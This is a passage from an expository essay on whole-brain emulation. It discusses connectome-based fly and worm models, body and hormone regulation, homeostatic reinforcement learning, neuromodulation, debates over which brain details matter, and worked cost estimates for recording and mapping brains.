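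| | Eon's fly | Digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons | Roundworm, 302 neurons |
| Sensory link | Chosen stimuli activate matching fly neurons | 148 body signals, mixed at random, enter 82 neurons |
| Motor link | A few known neurons adjust controllers by hand-set rules | A trained decoder reads the motor neurons |
| Source of the leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate flies | The decoder, also trained to imitate flies |

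The sphinx shows that realistic walking does not prove that the wiring behind it is right. It does not refute everything Eon did, because Eon connected taste neurons to taste and turning neurons to turning, and a worm's connectome could not fill those roles.

According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks that any random network joined to Eon's fly body in this way might have made it walk. He says nobody can tell whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random one without fuller details from the company. Shiu did not entirely disagree, accepting that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and saying he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The Transmitter also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon says it set the links by hand. Either way,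 the leg movements came from training, not from the connectome.

Brunton's team was not neutral. Eon had approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about working together the year before, but no collaboration followed. The team had begun the sphinx in December, before Eon released its video, but Brunton rushed to finish the preprint in response to the video.

### What the reviewers objected to

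The journal eLife published the paper unrevised, with comments from three reviewers. All three thought the warning was worthwhile but found the experiment too limited to support all of the paper's claims.

One reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim about random networks. They could have replaced the worm's connectome with a random network, shuffled its connections, or used a simpler system that changes over time. If the fly had walked equally well each time, that would have shown that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Earlier work makes that outcome likely. Eon Systems notes that another group's fly body already walks and flies realistically under trained controllers that take simple steering signals. Those controllers contain no connectome, although their success is not a direct test of the sphinx's decoder.

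Another objection concerns the choice of walking as the test. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so their wiring may be good at producing rhythms, and a fly's legs also need a rhythm to walk. Two reviewers suggested that the decoder might have found and used a real rhythm in the worm's circuit, in which case the sphinx would not be wholly meaningless. A behaviour such as navigating by sight would be a harder test, because the worm's rhythm would not help much.

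The reviewer who suggested trying a random network also wanted the warning to cover any model with many adjustable parameters, because such a model can fit a short stretch of behaviour with or without reinforcement learning. People who train these models sometimes argue that training stands in for the tuning of an animal's nervous system during development. That defence makes some sense when training adjusts things the animal really has, such as the strength of its synapses, but it is weaker when training adjusts an added network with no counterpart in the animal. Brunton and colleagues think that training the synapses as well would only make the problem worse, by giving the model more ways to fit the behaviour for the wrong reasons.

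One reviewer asked how the team would have known the model was useless if they had not deliberately built it that way. The walking would have looked the same if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. Shuffling the connectome would show whether the wiring mattered to the model. To find out whether it matters in the same way as in a fly, experimenters would have to silence or activate particular neurons in both the model and the fly and compare the results, ideally with neurons that played no part in building the model.

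### Physics and interface

In their 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a simulated body would need. They distinguished an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost exactly like the original. Early emulations would need only an adequate body. A body model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 ways of moving already ran on an ordinary workstation.

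Soft tissue costs more. Sandberg and Bostrom started from a simulation of 30 muscles in the arm and shoulder, which took 240 seconds to calculate one frame on a single processor capable of a few billion FLOP/s. A whole body has about 600 muscles, or 20 times as many. If the processor managed 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and the simulation has to show 25 frames per second, the total is:

(240 seconds) × (2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s) × 20 × (25 frames per second) = 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

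This agrees with their own figure of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fast reflexes might need an update every millisecond. If each update took as much work as a full frame, the total would rise to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is ten times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks, but far below the roughly 10²³ FLOP/s for a human brain at the Fugaku model's level of detail. Movement therefore strengthens the undercount claim only if the brain needs relatively little computing and the body needs a very detailed simulation.

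Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that simulating the body was unlikely to be a major bottleneck, but that even standing and walking might need fairly complex models because mechanics and nerve signals interact closely. They added that a new emulation might need time to learn to use its body. The two fly models support their conclusion about the physics, since both produced convincing movement with existing body models and a standard physics engine.

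Connecting the brain to that body is the harder problem. A modeller has to know which muscle each motor neuron reaches and how much force its spikes produce, as well as what each sensory neuron responds to and how strongly. One eLife reviewer objected to calling this an "interface", since a complete model of the neurons and muscles would leave no gap to bridge. That is a fair point, and it means that "interface" is mostly a name for physiology nobody has measured yet. Faster computers do not supply these measurements, so movement supports the copying claim much more than the undercount claim.

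Researchers have begun this work in flies. Erginkaya and Ache describe an atlas that matches the motor neurons of the wings and front legs to their muscles, and Eon suggests recording how the firing of each descending neuron changes what the fly does. A fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, so that project is large but imaginable. In a person, the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord has about a million fibres on each side, and no existing method can record them all while the person moves.

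## Regulating the body: internal signals, hormones and neuromodulators

The critic's third premise concerns the body's internal state, such as its temperature, blood sugar and heartbeat. Interoception is how the nervous system senses that state, and homeostasis is how the body keeps it within the range needed for life.

### One loop, from cold skin to warm blood

The inside of a human body stays close to 37 degrees Celsius. When someone walks outside on a cold day, the loop that keeps it there has five stages:

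1. Sensing: nerve endings in the skin fire faster as the skin cools. Their signals travel up the spinal cord to the hypothalamus, a region about the size of an almond at the base of the brain. Some neurons in the hypothalamus also respond to the temperature of the blood flowing past them.
2. Comparison: if the skin or the blood is colder than usual, circuits in the hypothalamus become more active.
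3. Output: autonomic nerves narrow the blood vessels in the skin and stimulate brown fat, a tissue that burns fuel to make heat. Motor neurons make the muscles shiver. The adrenal glands release the hormone adrenaline into the blood, which raises the body's heat production further.
4. Bodily change: the skin loses less heat while the muscles and fat produce more, so the body stops cooling.
5. Feedback: warmer blood reaches the hypothalamus, and the shivering dies down.

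The person may also put on a coat, using memory and planning to stay warm. Regulation therefore involves much of the brain, even though the hypothalamus coordinates the automatic part.

Shivering and sweating start at different body temperatures, and the body mostly stays between them. Physiologists often simplify this kind of feedback loop by describing it as holding the body at a set point, like a thermostat setting, but nobody has found a neuron that stores a target of 37°C.

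The loop as described corrects a problem after it has begun, but animals also act in advance. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol after the same distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and the animals cooled markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to start warming themselves before the drug could cool them.

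Allostasis is regulation in advance of need. On one view, the brain moves the set point as circumstances change. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) shows that fixed set points can produce similar behaviour, as long as the animal takes future deviations into account. In the paper's example, a fever is a deviation from normal temperature, but it helps the body fight an infection, so it can reduce the total deviation over the illness.

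### Reward as the relief of a need

Yoshida and colleagues build on a theory that connects regulation to learning. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually decides what counts as a reward, which doesn't explain where an animal's rewards come from. Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the relief of a bodily need, an idea they first set out in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011).

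They represent the state of the body as a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each regulated variable. Each has a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points at once:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = (D before the outcome) − (D after the outcome)

When n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of water and 2 units short of food, in comparable units. Its drive is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. A meal that cuts the food deficit to 0.5 reduces the drive to √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The reward is the difference, also about 1.12.

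Other values of n and m reproduce more of what animals do. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal short only of food has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. One unit of food reduces the drive by 4 − 1 = 3 when the deficit is 2, but by only 1 − 0 = 1 when the deficit is 1, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the animal with a food deficit of 2 is also 3 units short of water, the same unit of food reduces the drive by only √97 − √82, or about 0.8. Experiments have found this kind of competition between needs, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

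With the same numbers, the animal avoids risk. At a deficit of 2, one unit of food for certain is worth 3. An even chance of two units or nothing is worth either 4 or 0, an average of 2. The animal therefore prefers the certain unit, even though both options provide the same amount of food on average.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks as much of this reward as possible will keep its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If D₀ is the drive at the start, adding up the rewards over a long future gives:

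total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (total discounted deviation)

D₀ is fixed, so the animal can increase the left side only by reducing the deviation on the right. The condition on γ is essential because if γ were 1, all the intermediate rises and falls in drive would cancel. Only the first and last states would count, so an animal that starved for a week and then recovered would do as well as one that ate every day.

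The theory needs an extra assumption about taste. In one experiment, thirsty animals could peck a key to receive water. They learned to use the key when the water arrived in the mouth, but not when it went straight into the stomach through a tube, although this relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates the benefit of food or water from its taste and feel, before the body has absorbed any. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories.

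This takes little computing power. The drive is a short formula, and any standard learning method can use the reward it defines. Yoshida and colleagues propose building the drive into robots, which could learn to satisfy several needs without a designer specifying each reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) already applies the theory to simulated agents, whose interoception is just a signal that tracks the state of a simulated body. A robot could treat its battery charge and motor temperature similarly. But engineers can also train a system with rewards unrelated to its upkeep, as DeepMind did when it rewarded AlphaGo Zero for winning at Go. Homeostatic reward is therefore one way to motivate a machine, and anyone who claims it is necessary would need to show that the other ways fail.

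### One circuit, several rhythms

The body also affects thought through chemistry. A neurotransmitter at a fast synapse opens ion channels directly, and its effect ends within a fraction of a second. Most neuromodulators instead bind to receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell. These reactions can make the cell fire more readily or change the strength of its synapses. According to a textbook that Carlsmith cites, such effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

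Hormones and neuromodulators can change how the brain works without changing its wiring. When someone hears footsteps behind them at night, a cluster of a few tens of thousands of neurons in the brainstem releases noradrenaline across much of the brain, which makes the person more alert. The adrenal glands release cortisol, a hormone that enters the brain and affects how well it stores memories. Over days, leptin, a hormone from fat cells, changes how appealing food is.

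The clearest evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In 1990, Patsy Dickinson, Carol Mecsas and Eve Marder showed that a single neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that neurons release as a signal, could merge two separate rhythms in a lobster into one new rhythm. The cells and their connections stayed the same, so someone who had only the wiring diagram could not have told which rhythm the animal was producing.

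In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the same circuit, each with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Many very different versions produced nearly the same rhythm, so a modeller may not need to measure every value exactly. However, a model that matches one rhythm can still fail when the chemistry changes. Marder told Carlsmith that the real circuit's mechanisms also keep its transitions between modes smooth, and that most computational models cannot reproduce this.

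### The worm's other network

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* encodes over 300 neuropeptides, more than the worm has neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm also has about 150 receptors for these peptides, and that biologists have identified 461 pairs in which a peptide activates a receptor. A peptide can act on several receptors, and vice versa. Together they form a second network on top of the wiring, with its own hub neurons that are especially rich in these signals.

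Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how much this second network matters from one moment to the next by stimulating neurons one at a time (*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, 2022; journal version 2023). They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and changed in fluorescence with their activity. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

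They then used the worm's connectome to simulate how signals should spread, and compared the results with their measurements. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs that the simulation linked strongly tended to show larger responses. But the measured signals differed from the predictions in many places, partly because neuropeptides carried signals between neurons with no direct connection, often within seconds or less. Randi and colleagues confirmed this with mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The measured atlas also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

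Only 6% of the pairs passed the strict test for a connection. Most of the other 94% also failed the test for being unconnected, so they may still be connected. The worms were held still, so the atlas may miss signals that appear only when a worm moves or feeds. Even with these limits, the result raises a problem for the minimal standard of emulation, because a worm model could meet that standard while omitting signals that travel between neurons within seconds.

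The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons. Some of them affect behaviour, although they were long thought to do little except supply and protect neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming had no effect on the scene around them. Star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes accumulated a signal with each failed attempt, and this signal eventually led the fish to stop swimming. A faithful model of that fish would need to include the astrocytes, or at least something that tracked failed attempts in the same way.

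### Cheap to compute, hard to measure

Carlsmith accepts that these chemicals and cells matter, but doubts that they add much to the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Most chemical signals are slow, because the molecules have to drift through the fluid between cells. The signals often reach whole groups of neurons rather than single targets. They are also infrequent. By one estimate he cites, a nerve ending may fire around 400 times before it releases a single packet of a neuropeptide.

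His argument about glia is based partly on energy use. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would mean that neurons account for 96% of the energy used in the brain's grey matter, where most of the synapses are. If glia did most of the brain's information processing, they would have to do it with a very small share of the energy.

A rough calculation supports him for signals that spread widely. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10⁹ cubes that are 0.1 millimetres wide. If a program tracked 100 chemicals in each cube, and updated each one ten times per second at 10 FLOP per update, it would need:

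(1.2 × 10⁹ cubes) × (100 chemicals) × (10 updates per second) × (10 FLOP) = 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

Working out the effect on each neuron takes more computation. Doing this ten times per second for 10¹¹ neurons, at 100 FLOP per neuron each time, takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Together, these calculations need about a tenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

The conclusion that body chemistry adds little computation is less secure if each synapse has its own mix of receptors that the program must model separately. Even one FLOP per synapse, ten times per second, comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's wider range but no longer a small addition. He offers his view as a best guess, and Marder cautioned him that the usual division between fast and slow processes, which interact in a real brain, partly reflects what people can measure and compute.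 Still, body chemistry only modestly supports the claim that estimates of the brain's computing power are too low.

It supports the copying claim much more strongly. To run the program above, a modeller would have to know which chemicals each neuron releases, which receptors it has and how each receptor affects it. Zanichelli and colleagues write that most brain models leave out neuromodulation. Fluorescent sensors can show these chemicals in a living brain, but only for a small fraction of the hundreds that exist. Most connectomes also don't record which receptors a synapse has. Finding the worm's 461 pairs took a dedicated screening effort, even though the worm has only 300 neurons.

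### Does most of the detail matter?

The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless expects emulations to be feasible. His argument came out of a dispute with the writer Timothy Lee. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argued that engineers can make one computer emulate another only because people designed both. Engineers know from the design which details matter, so the emulator can ignore the rest. Nobody designed the brain, so a modeller has to guess which details matter. Lee expected small errors in the model of each neuron to grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

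In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that no person designed the brain, but replies that natural selection shaped it to turn certain inputs into suitable outputs. Such a device has far more physical detail than signal, and it would be useless if its outputs depended on every stray vibration or change in temperature. Evolution must therefore have insulated the brain's signals from most of the rest of its physics. The weather has no such function, so nothing insulates a storm from small disturbances. To emulate a brain, one would need to find only the signals and how each part transforms them.

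In a later interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said more simply that engineers need to understand how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement works. Lee (2011) still disagreed in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, citing protein folding as a case where people knew the small parts in detail but could not predict the whole. That example is weaker now, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of most proteins with high accuracy. But AlphaFold learns from known structures rather than following the physics of folding, so in the terms used here it is a simulation and not an emulation.

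Hanson's evidence is that brains keep working after a knock on the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, even though some of those drugs interfere directly with neurotransmitters. The observation about drugs is true, but it supports him only up to a point. About 100 micrograms of LSD can distort perception for most of a day, and an anaesthetic can remove consciousness in under a minute. The brain is not insulated from these substances, since they act on receptors it uses for its own signals. Hanson could rightly reply that such receptors belong on his list of signals. But then his argument shows only that the list is far shorter than a full physical description, and it could still include every receptor type in the brain.

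The liver and kidneys clear a drug within hours or days, but a modelling error that gave an emulation the wrong receptor strengths would affect it until someone corrected it.

Evidence from hormone disorders is more mixed. An adult whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone often becomes slow, forgetful and depressed. The hormone matters even more to a developing brain, and a baby born without enough of it will usually have a lasting intellectual disability unless treated in time. Yet most adults recover with one tablet a day, at a dose that a doctor checks only occasionally, so the brain needs the hormone but can manage without the gland's moment-to-moment control. People who have lost the whole pituitary gland, which controls several other glands, can also live for decades on replacement hormones.

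Spinal injuries instead show what happens when the brain loses nerve signals from the body. A complete injury high in the neck cuts off most sensation below it, along with the brain's control of sweating and of many blood vessels. People with such injuries can overheat in a warm room, so they or their carers have to manage their temperature. Most can still reason, remember and hold a conversation as before. But the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, reaches the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still arrive in the blood. These cases therefore show that a mind can keep working after losing much of the body's input, but not that it could after losing all of it.

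Hanson claims that emulations could replace human workers across most of the economy. He says that even imperfect emulations, equivalent to people on mild drugs, would perform tasks well enough for this. An emulation meant to be a particular person, with that person's moods and preferences, has to meet a higher standard.

### What a brain without a body would need

An emulation without a body would need something to replace the signals that the body normally sends, because the brain treats a missing signal as information about the body. For example, the stretch sensors in the large arteries fire less as blood pressure falls. If they stopped altogether, the brain would respond as though the pressure had collapsed. Similarly, people born without working leptin are constantly and intensely hungry because their brains receive no sign that the body has any fat.

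| Signal | Where it comes from | How fast it normally changes | What the brain would do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Stretch sensors in large arteries | With each heartbeat | Try to speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels |
| Leptin | Fat cells | Over hours to days | Act as if starving |
| Thyroid hormone | Thyroid gland | Over days to weeks | Become slower |

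The simplest substitute is a constant, healthy value for each signal. As the thyroid tablets show, that may be enough for some hormones, but it is less likely to work for fast feedback loops. If the brain model sent a command to raise the heart rate and the blood pressure signal stayed the same, the model would get no feedback to stop and might keep increasing the command. To avoid this, the modeller needs a simulated body that responds to the brain model's commands and sends the resulting signals back.

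Simulating the body takes little computing power. HumMod, which Robert Hester and colleagues described in 2011, models human physiology with nearly 5,000 variables, from blood flow to kidney function, and runs on an ordinary computer. Turning its numbers into the right spikes is harder. The vagus nerve on each side contains roughly 100,000 fibres, most of which carry signals towards the brain, and nobody knows what each fibre signals in any particular person. Connecting a brain model to muscles is difficult for the same reason, because the physiology is not known in enough detail.

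Nobody knows how long such an emulation would stay stable, because nobody has built one. In the 1960s the neurosurgeon Robert White kept isolated monkey brains electrically active for hours by connecting them to a blood supply. This suggests that brain activity does not stop immediately when the body's nerve signals do. But the blood still supplied oxygen, sugar and hormones, and electrical activity alone does not amount to normal thought.

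Existing models offer little guidance either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that could predict the worms' neural activity for about 20 seconds before losing accuracy. Those networks were statistical and had no body, so an emulation might do better. Eon's virtual fly has no hunger or hormones, so it can't drift out of balance in this way, and researchers can't use it to learn how to prevent such drift. A serious test would have to run for days to cover sleep and the slower hormones.

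A system built only to do a person's work faces none of this. It has no hypothalamus that expects a pulse.

### Whether regulation is the basis of feeling

Some neuroscientists think that a system without a living body to look after would lack feelings, however capable it was. Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that feelings begin as the brain's representation of the state of the body. An organism can tell from hunger, pain and calm how well it is staying alive, and he thinks more complex emotions grew out of these feelings. Anil Seth, in his 2021 book *Being You*, starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals. On his account, emotions and the basic sense of being a self come from predictions the brain makes about the inside of the body in order to control it. He doubts that intelligence alone would give a computer such experiences.

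Damasio proposed that bodily reactions help people make good decisions by marking some options as dangerous before people have worked out why. In the 1990s he, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with a card game in which some decks paid well but lost money over time. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, and gradually came to avoid those decks. Patients with damage to the lower front of the brain did neither. But in a 2001 study by North and O'Carroll, people with high spinal injuries played the game about as well as anyone else, so good decisions do not seem to depend on signals that travel through the spinal cord. Damasio can reply that bodily signals could still reach the brain by other routes, or that the brain can imagine a bodily reaction without the body having it.

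The claim about feeling is much harder to test. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it is made of. On this view, an emulation that reproduced the whole pattern of regulation, including the simulated body, would feel hunger as the original did. Hanson argues similarly in another post on Overcoming Bias that if minds are signal processors, quite different physical devices can do the same processing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), dismissed the theories behind this as "eccentric tautologies". If "mind" simply means a signal processor, a copy of the processor trivially has a mind, but that does not establish whether the copy feels anything.

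The philosopher David Chalmers gave a better argument for functionalism in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes, so they still say they are in pain when they stub a toe. If feeling depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish at some point without the person being able to notice or mention it, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Someone who agrees with Seth can answer that no chip could reproduce everything a neuron does, since a neuron also has to keep itself alive, and that feeling may depend on this.

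Damasio is more open than Seth to the possibility of machines with feelings. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, damageable materials with sensors throughout, so that they would have a condition of their own to protect. They thought such robots might develop something like feelings. If so, feelings would depend on having something to lose, which a machine could have without being alive. A test of what the machine can do would not detect these feelings, because a robot that only behaved as if it cared about its condition would get the same score.

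## Measuring a brain well enough to copy it

A modeller who connects a brain model to eyes, muscles or hormones soon needs measurements that nobody has made. The same is true inside the brain, on a much larger scale. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of copying a brain into three steps:

1. Recording: while the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, ideally as it moves about normally. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off to see which others respond.
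2. Mapping: after the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), photograph each slice and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. This gives them the connectome.
3. Fitting: they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust its unknown values until it reproduces the recordings. They then test it on recordings they had held back, or connect it to a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

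Recordings show how often neurons fire and what they respond to. But if two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. A connectome shows which neurons connect directly, but it is mapped from preserved tissue, which has no activity. Testing whether these measurements are enough to explain the animal's behavior requires a model that uses both. If the model has the right wiring and still makes wrong predictions, either a measurement or an equation is missing.

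Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want both a map and recordings of activity from one animal have to finish recording before the cutting starts. Few teams have done both. The American MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue.

### Recording living neurons

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart. The table compares the largest recordings with the largest wiring maps as of late 2026. The shares of neurons recorded come from Schons's 2025 guide.

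| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring mapped down to synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | 50% | Whole nervous system, in more than one animal |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 80% | Whole brain imaged and traced, proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | 1% | Whole brain and nerve cord, in both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
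| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | One cubic millimetre, 0.00008% of the brain |

The 1% figure for the fly is hard to reconcile with Zanichelli and colleagues' statement that researchers have imaged tens of thousands of neurons at once in both flies and fish. But neither source gives a figure near 90% for the fly.

The largest recordings use calcium imaging. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into the cell. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows when this happens and film the glow through a microscope. This works best in zebrafish larvae and worms because their bodies are transparent. But the glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, which lasts about a millisecond, and the microscope usually returns to each neuron only 1 to 30 times per second. As a result, the film shows that a neuron was active, but often not how many times it fired.

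The recordings are also short. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues published one of the larger worm datasets, covering about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms. They recorded each worm for 16 minutes, less than a thousandth of its two-week life, at 1.7 images per second.

Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they pick up only nearby neurons, at most a few thousand at once. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage. In zebrafish larvae, it has gone from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands, though only for short periods. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings now capture about 100 times as much per second as in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the speed.

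They don't expect this progress to reach whole mammalian brains in the foreseeable future. Mouse tissue scatters light, so microscopes produce clear images only near the surface, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons thinks robust whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. In people, doctors record single neurons only when a patient's treatment requires electrodes.

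### Mapping the wiring

Researchers have made faster progress with dead tissue. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 125 million synaptic connections and over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier finished map. *Cell* published the map in September 2026, after a decade of work by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others. Three months earlier, *Nature* had published another map of a fly's nervous system, with around 160,000 neurons, according to *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026).

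The preprint of the male map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), sorts the neurons into 11,691 types, with an average of about 14 neurons per type. Even though the fly is only the size of a sesame seed, a modeller who measured just one neuron of each type would have to measure nearly 12,000 cells.

Maps of several animals also show how much individuals differ. Januszewski and Jain describe a neuron with two more branches in the male fly than in the female. Even genetically identical worms differ in some synapses. Researchers could model a generic fly from any good map, but to copy a particular person they would need a map of that person's brain.

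Harvard University and Google have released images of the whole brain of a seven-day-old zebrafish larva, which contain 187,053 cell bodies. Petkova, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain*, report 30 million synapses in that brain. They also used fluorescent labels to identify more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, which researchers mostly had to infer in earlier connectomes. A separate project, described in Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, comes closest to the full three-step plan in an animal with a backbone. The team recorded brain activity in a young zebrafish as it behaved, then mapped the wiring of the same brain, but has so far released only a preliminary version.

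The largest finished maps of mammalian brain tissue cover tiny volumes. One covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain.

The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues state its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. For a brain of 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the share is:

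1 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00008%

Their larger figure is therefore about right, and the smaller would require a brain of 100 litres. Even within this sample, researchers have fully proofread only 104 of roughly 16,000 identified cells.

### What a complete map would cost

The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map:

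70 million neurons × $100 = $7 billion

Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. Measuring a human brain at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion.

Mouse neurons currently cost more than that, over $1,000 each by Schons's estimate, because their branches are long and hard to follow. He expects the cost to fall a long way. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, he writes that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The table extends these estimates to a human brain at the same cost per neuron. It also includes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, in which imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

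| Basis | Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent small brains | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Mouse tissue at present | Over $1,000 | Over $70 billion | Over $86 trillion |
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $100 to $300 | $7 billion to $21 billion | $9 trillion to $26 trillion |
| Schons's forecast | $1.40 | $100 million | $120 billion |

The table's figures for a human brain are probably too low on every basis, because much of the work depends on the volume of tissue. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so Schons's forecast comes to $200,000 per cubic millimetre. At that rate, the 1.2 million cubic millimetres of a human brain would cost $240 billion, twice the figure in the table. That is still less than the Apollo programme, which cost around $300 billion in today's money.

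His forecast relies on three advances. The most mature is expansion microscopy, which uses a swelling gel to stretch the tissue. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing fine axons. If the gel stretches the tissue to 20 times its original width, points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. Light microscopes are faster than electron microscopes and can also show stained molecules.

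The other two advances reduce proofreading. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons produce random combinations of proteins, which antibodies then stain, so each cell carries a kind of barcode. When the software loses track of an axon at a damaged slice, it can search for the same barcode on the far side. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. Neurons that are far apart can share a barcode without causing confusion, so this could be enough for a brain with many more than a million neurons. But the cells have to make the proteins while alive, using genes delivered by a virus, and asking a person to undergo this would be very different from treating a mouse.

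Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, makes it possible to proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, spending the entire $100 million on them would pay only about $13 an hour and leave nothing for imaging. The forecast therefore assumes that barcodes or better software will take over most of the remaining checking.

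Storing the images is a separate problem. Suppose the microscope divides the tissue into cubes 10 nanometres wide and saves two bytes for each:

(100,000)³ cubes per cubic millimetre × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2 petabytes

A mouse brain then needs 1,000 petabytes, or one exabyte, and a human brain about 2.4 million petabytes, or 2.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. That is about a million times the memory a running model with simplified cells would use. At $15 per terabyte, the drives for one human brain would cost $36 billion. New compression methods have reduced such data by a factor of up to 128, which would bring the cost below $300 million. A team could save more by deleting the images once it had traced the wiring, but it could not then go back for a detail that later turned out to matter.

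All this applies only to copying. The developers of language models did not have to map any brain at all.

### What the wiring leaves open

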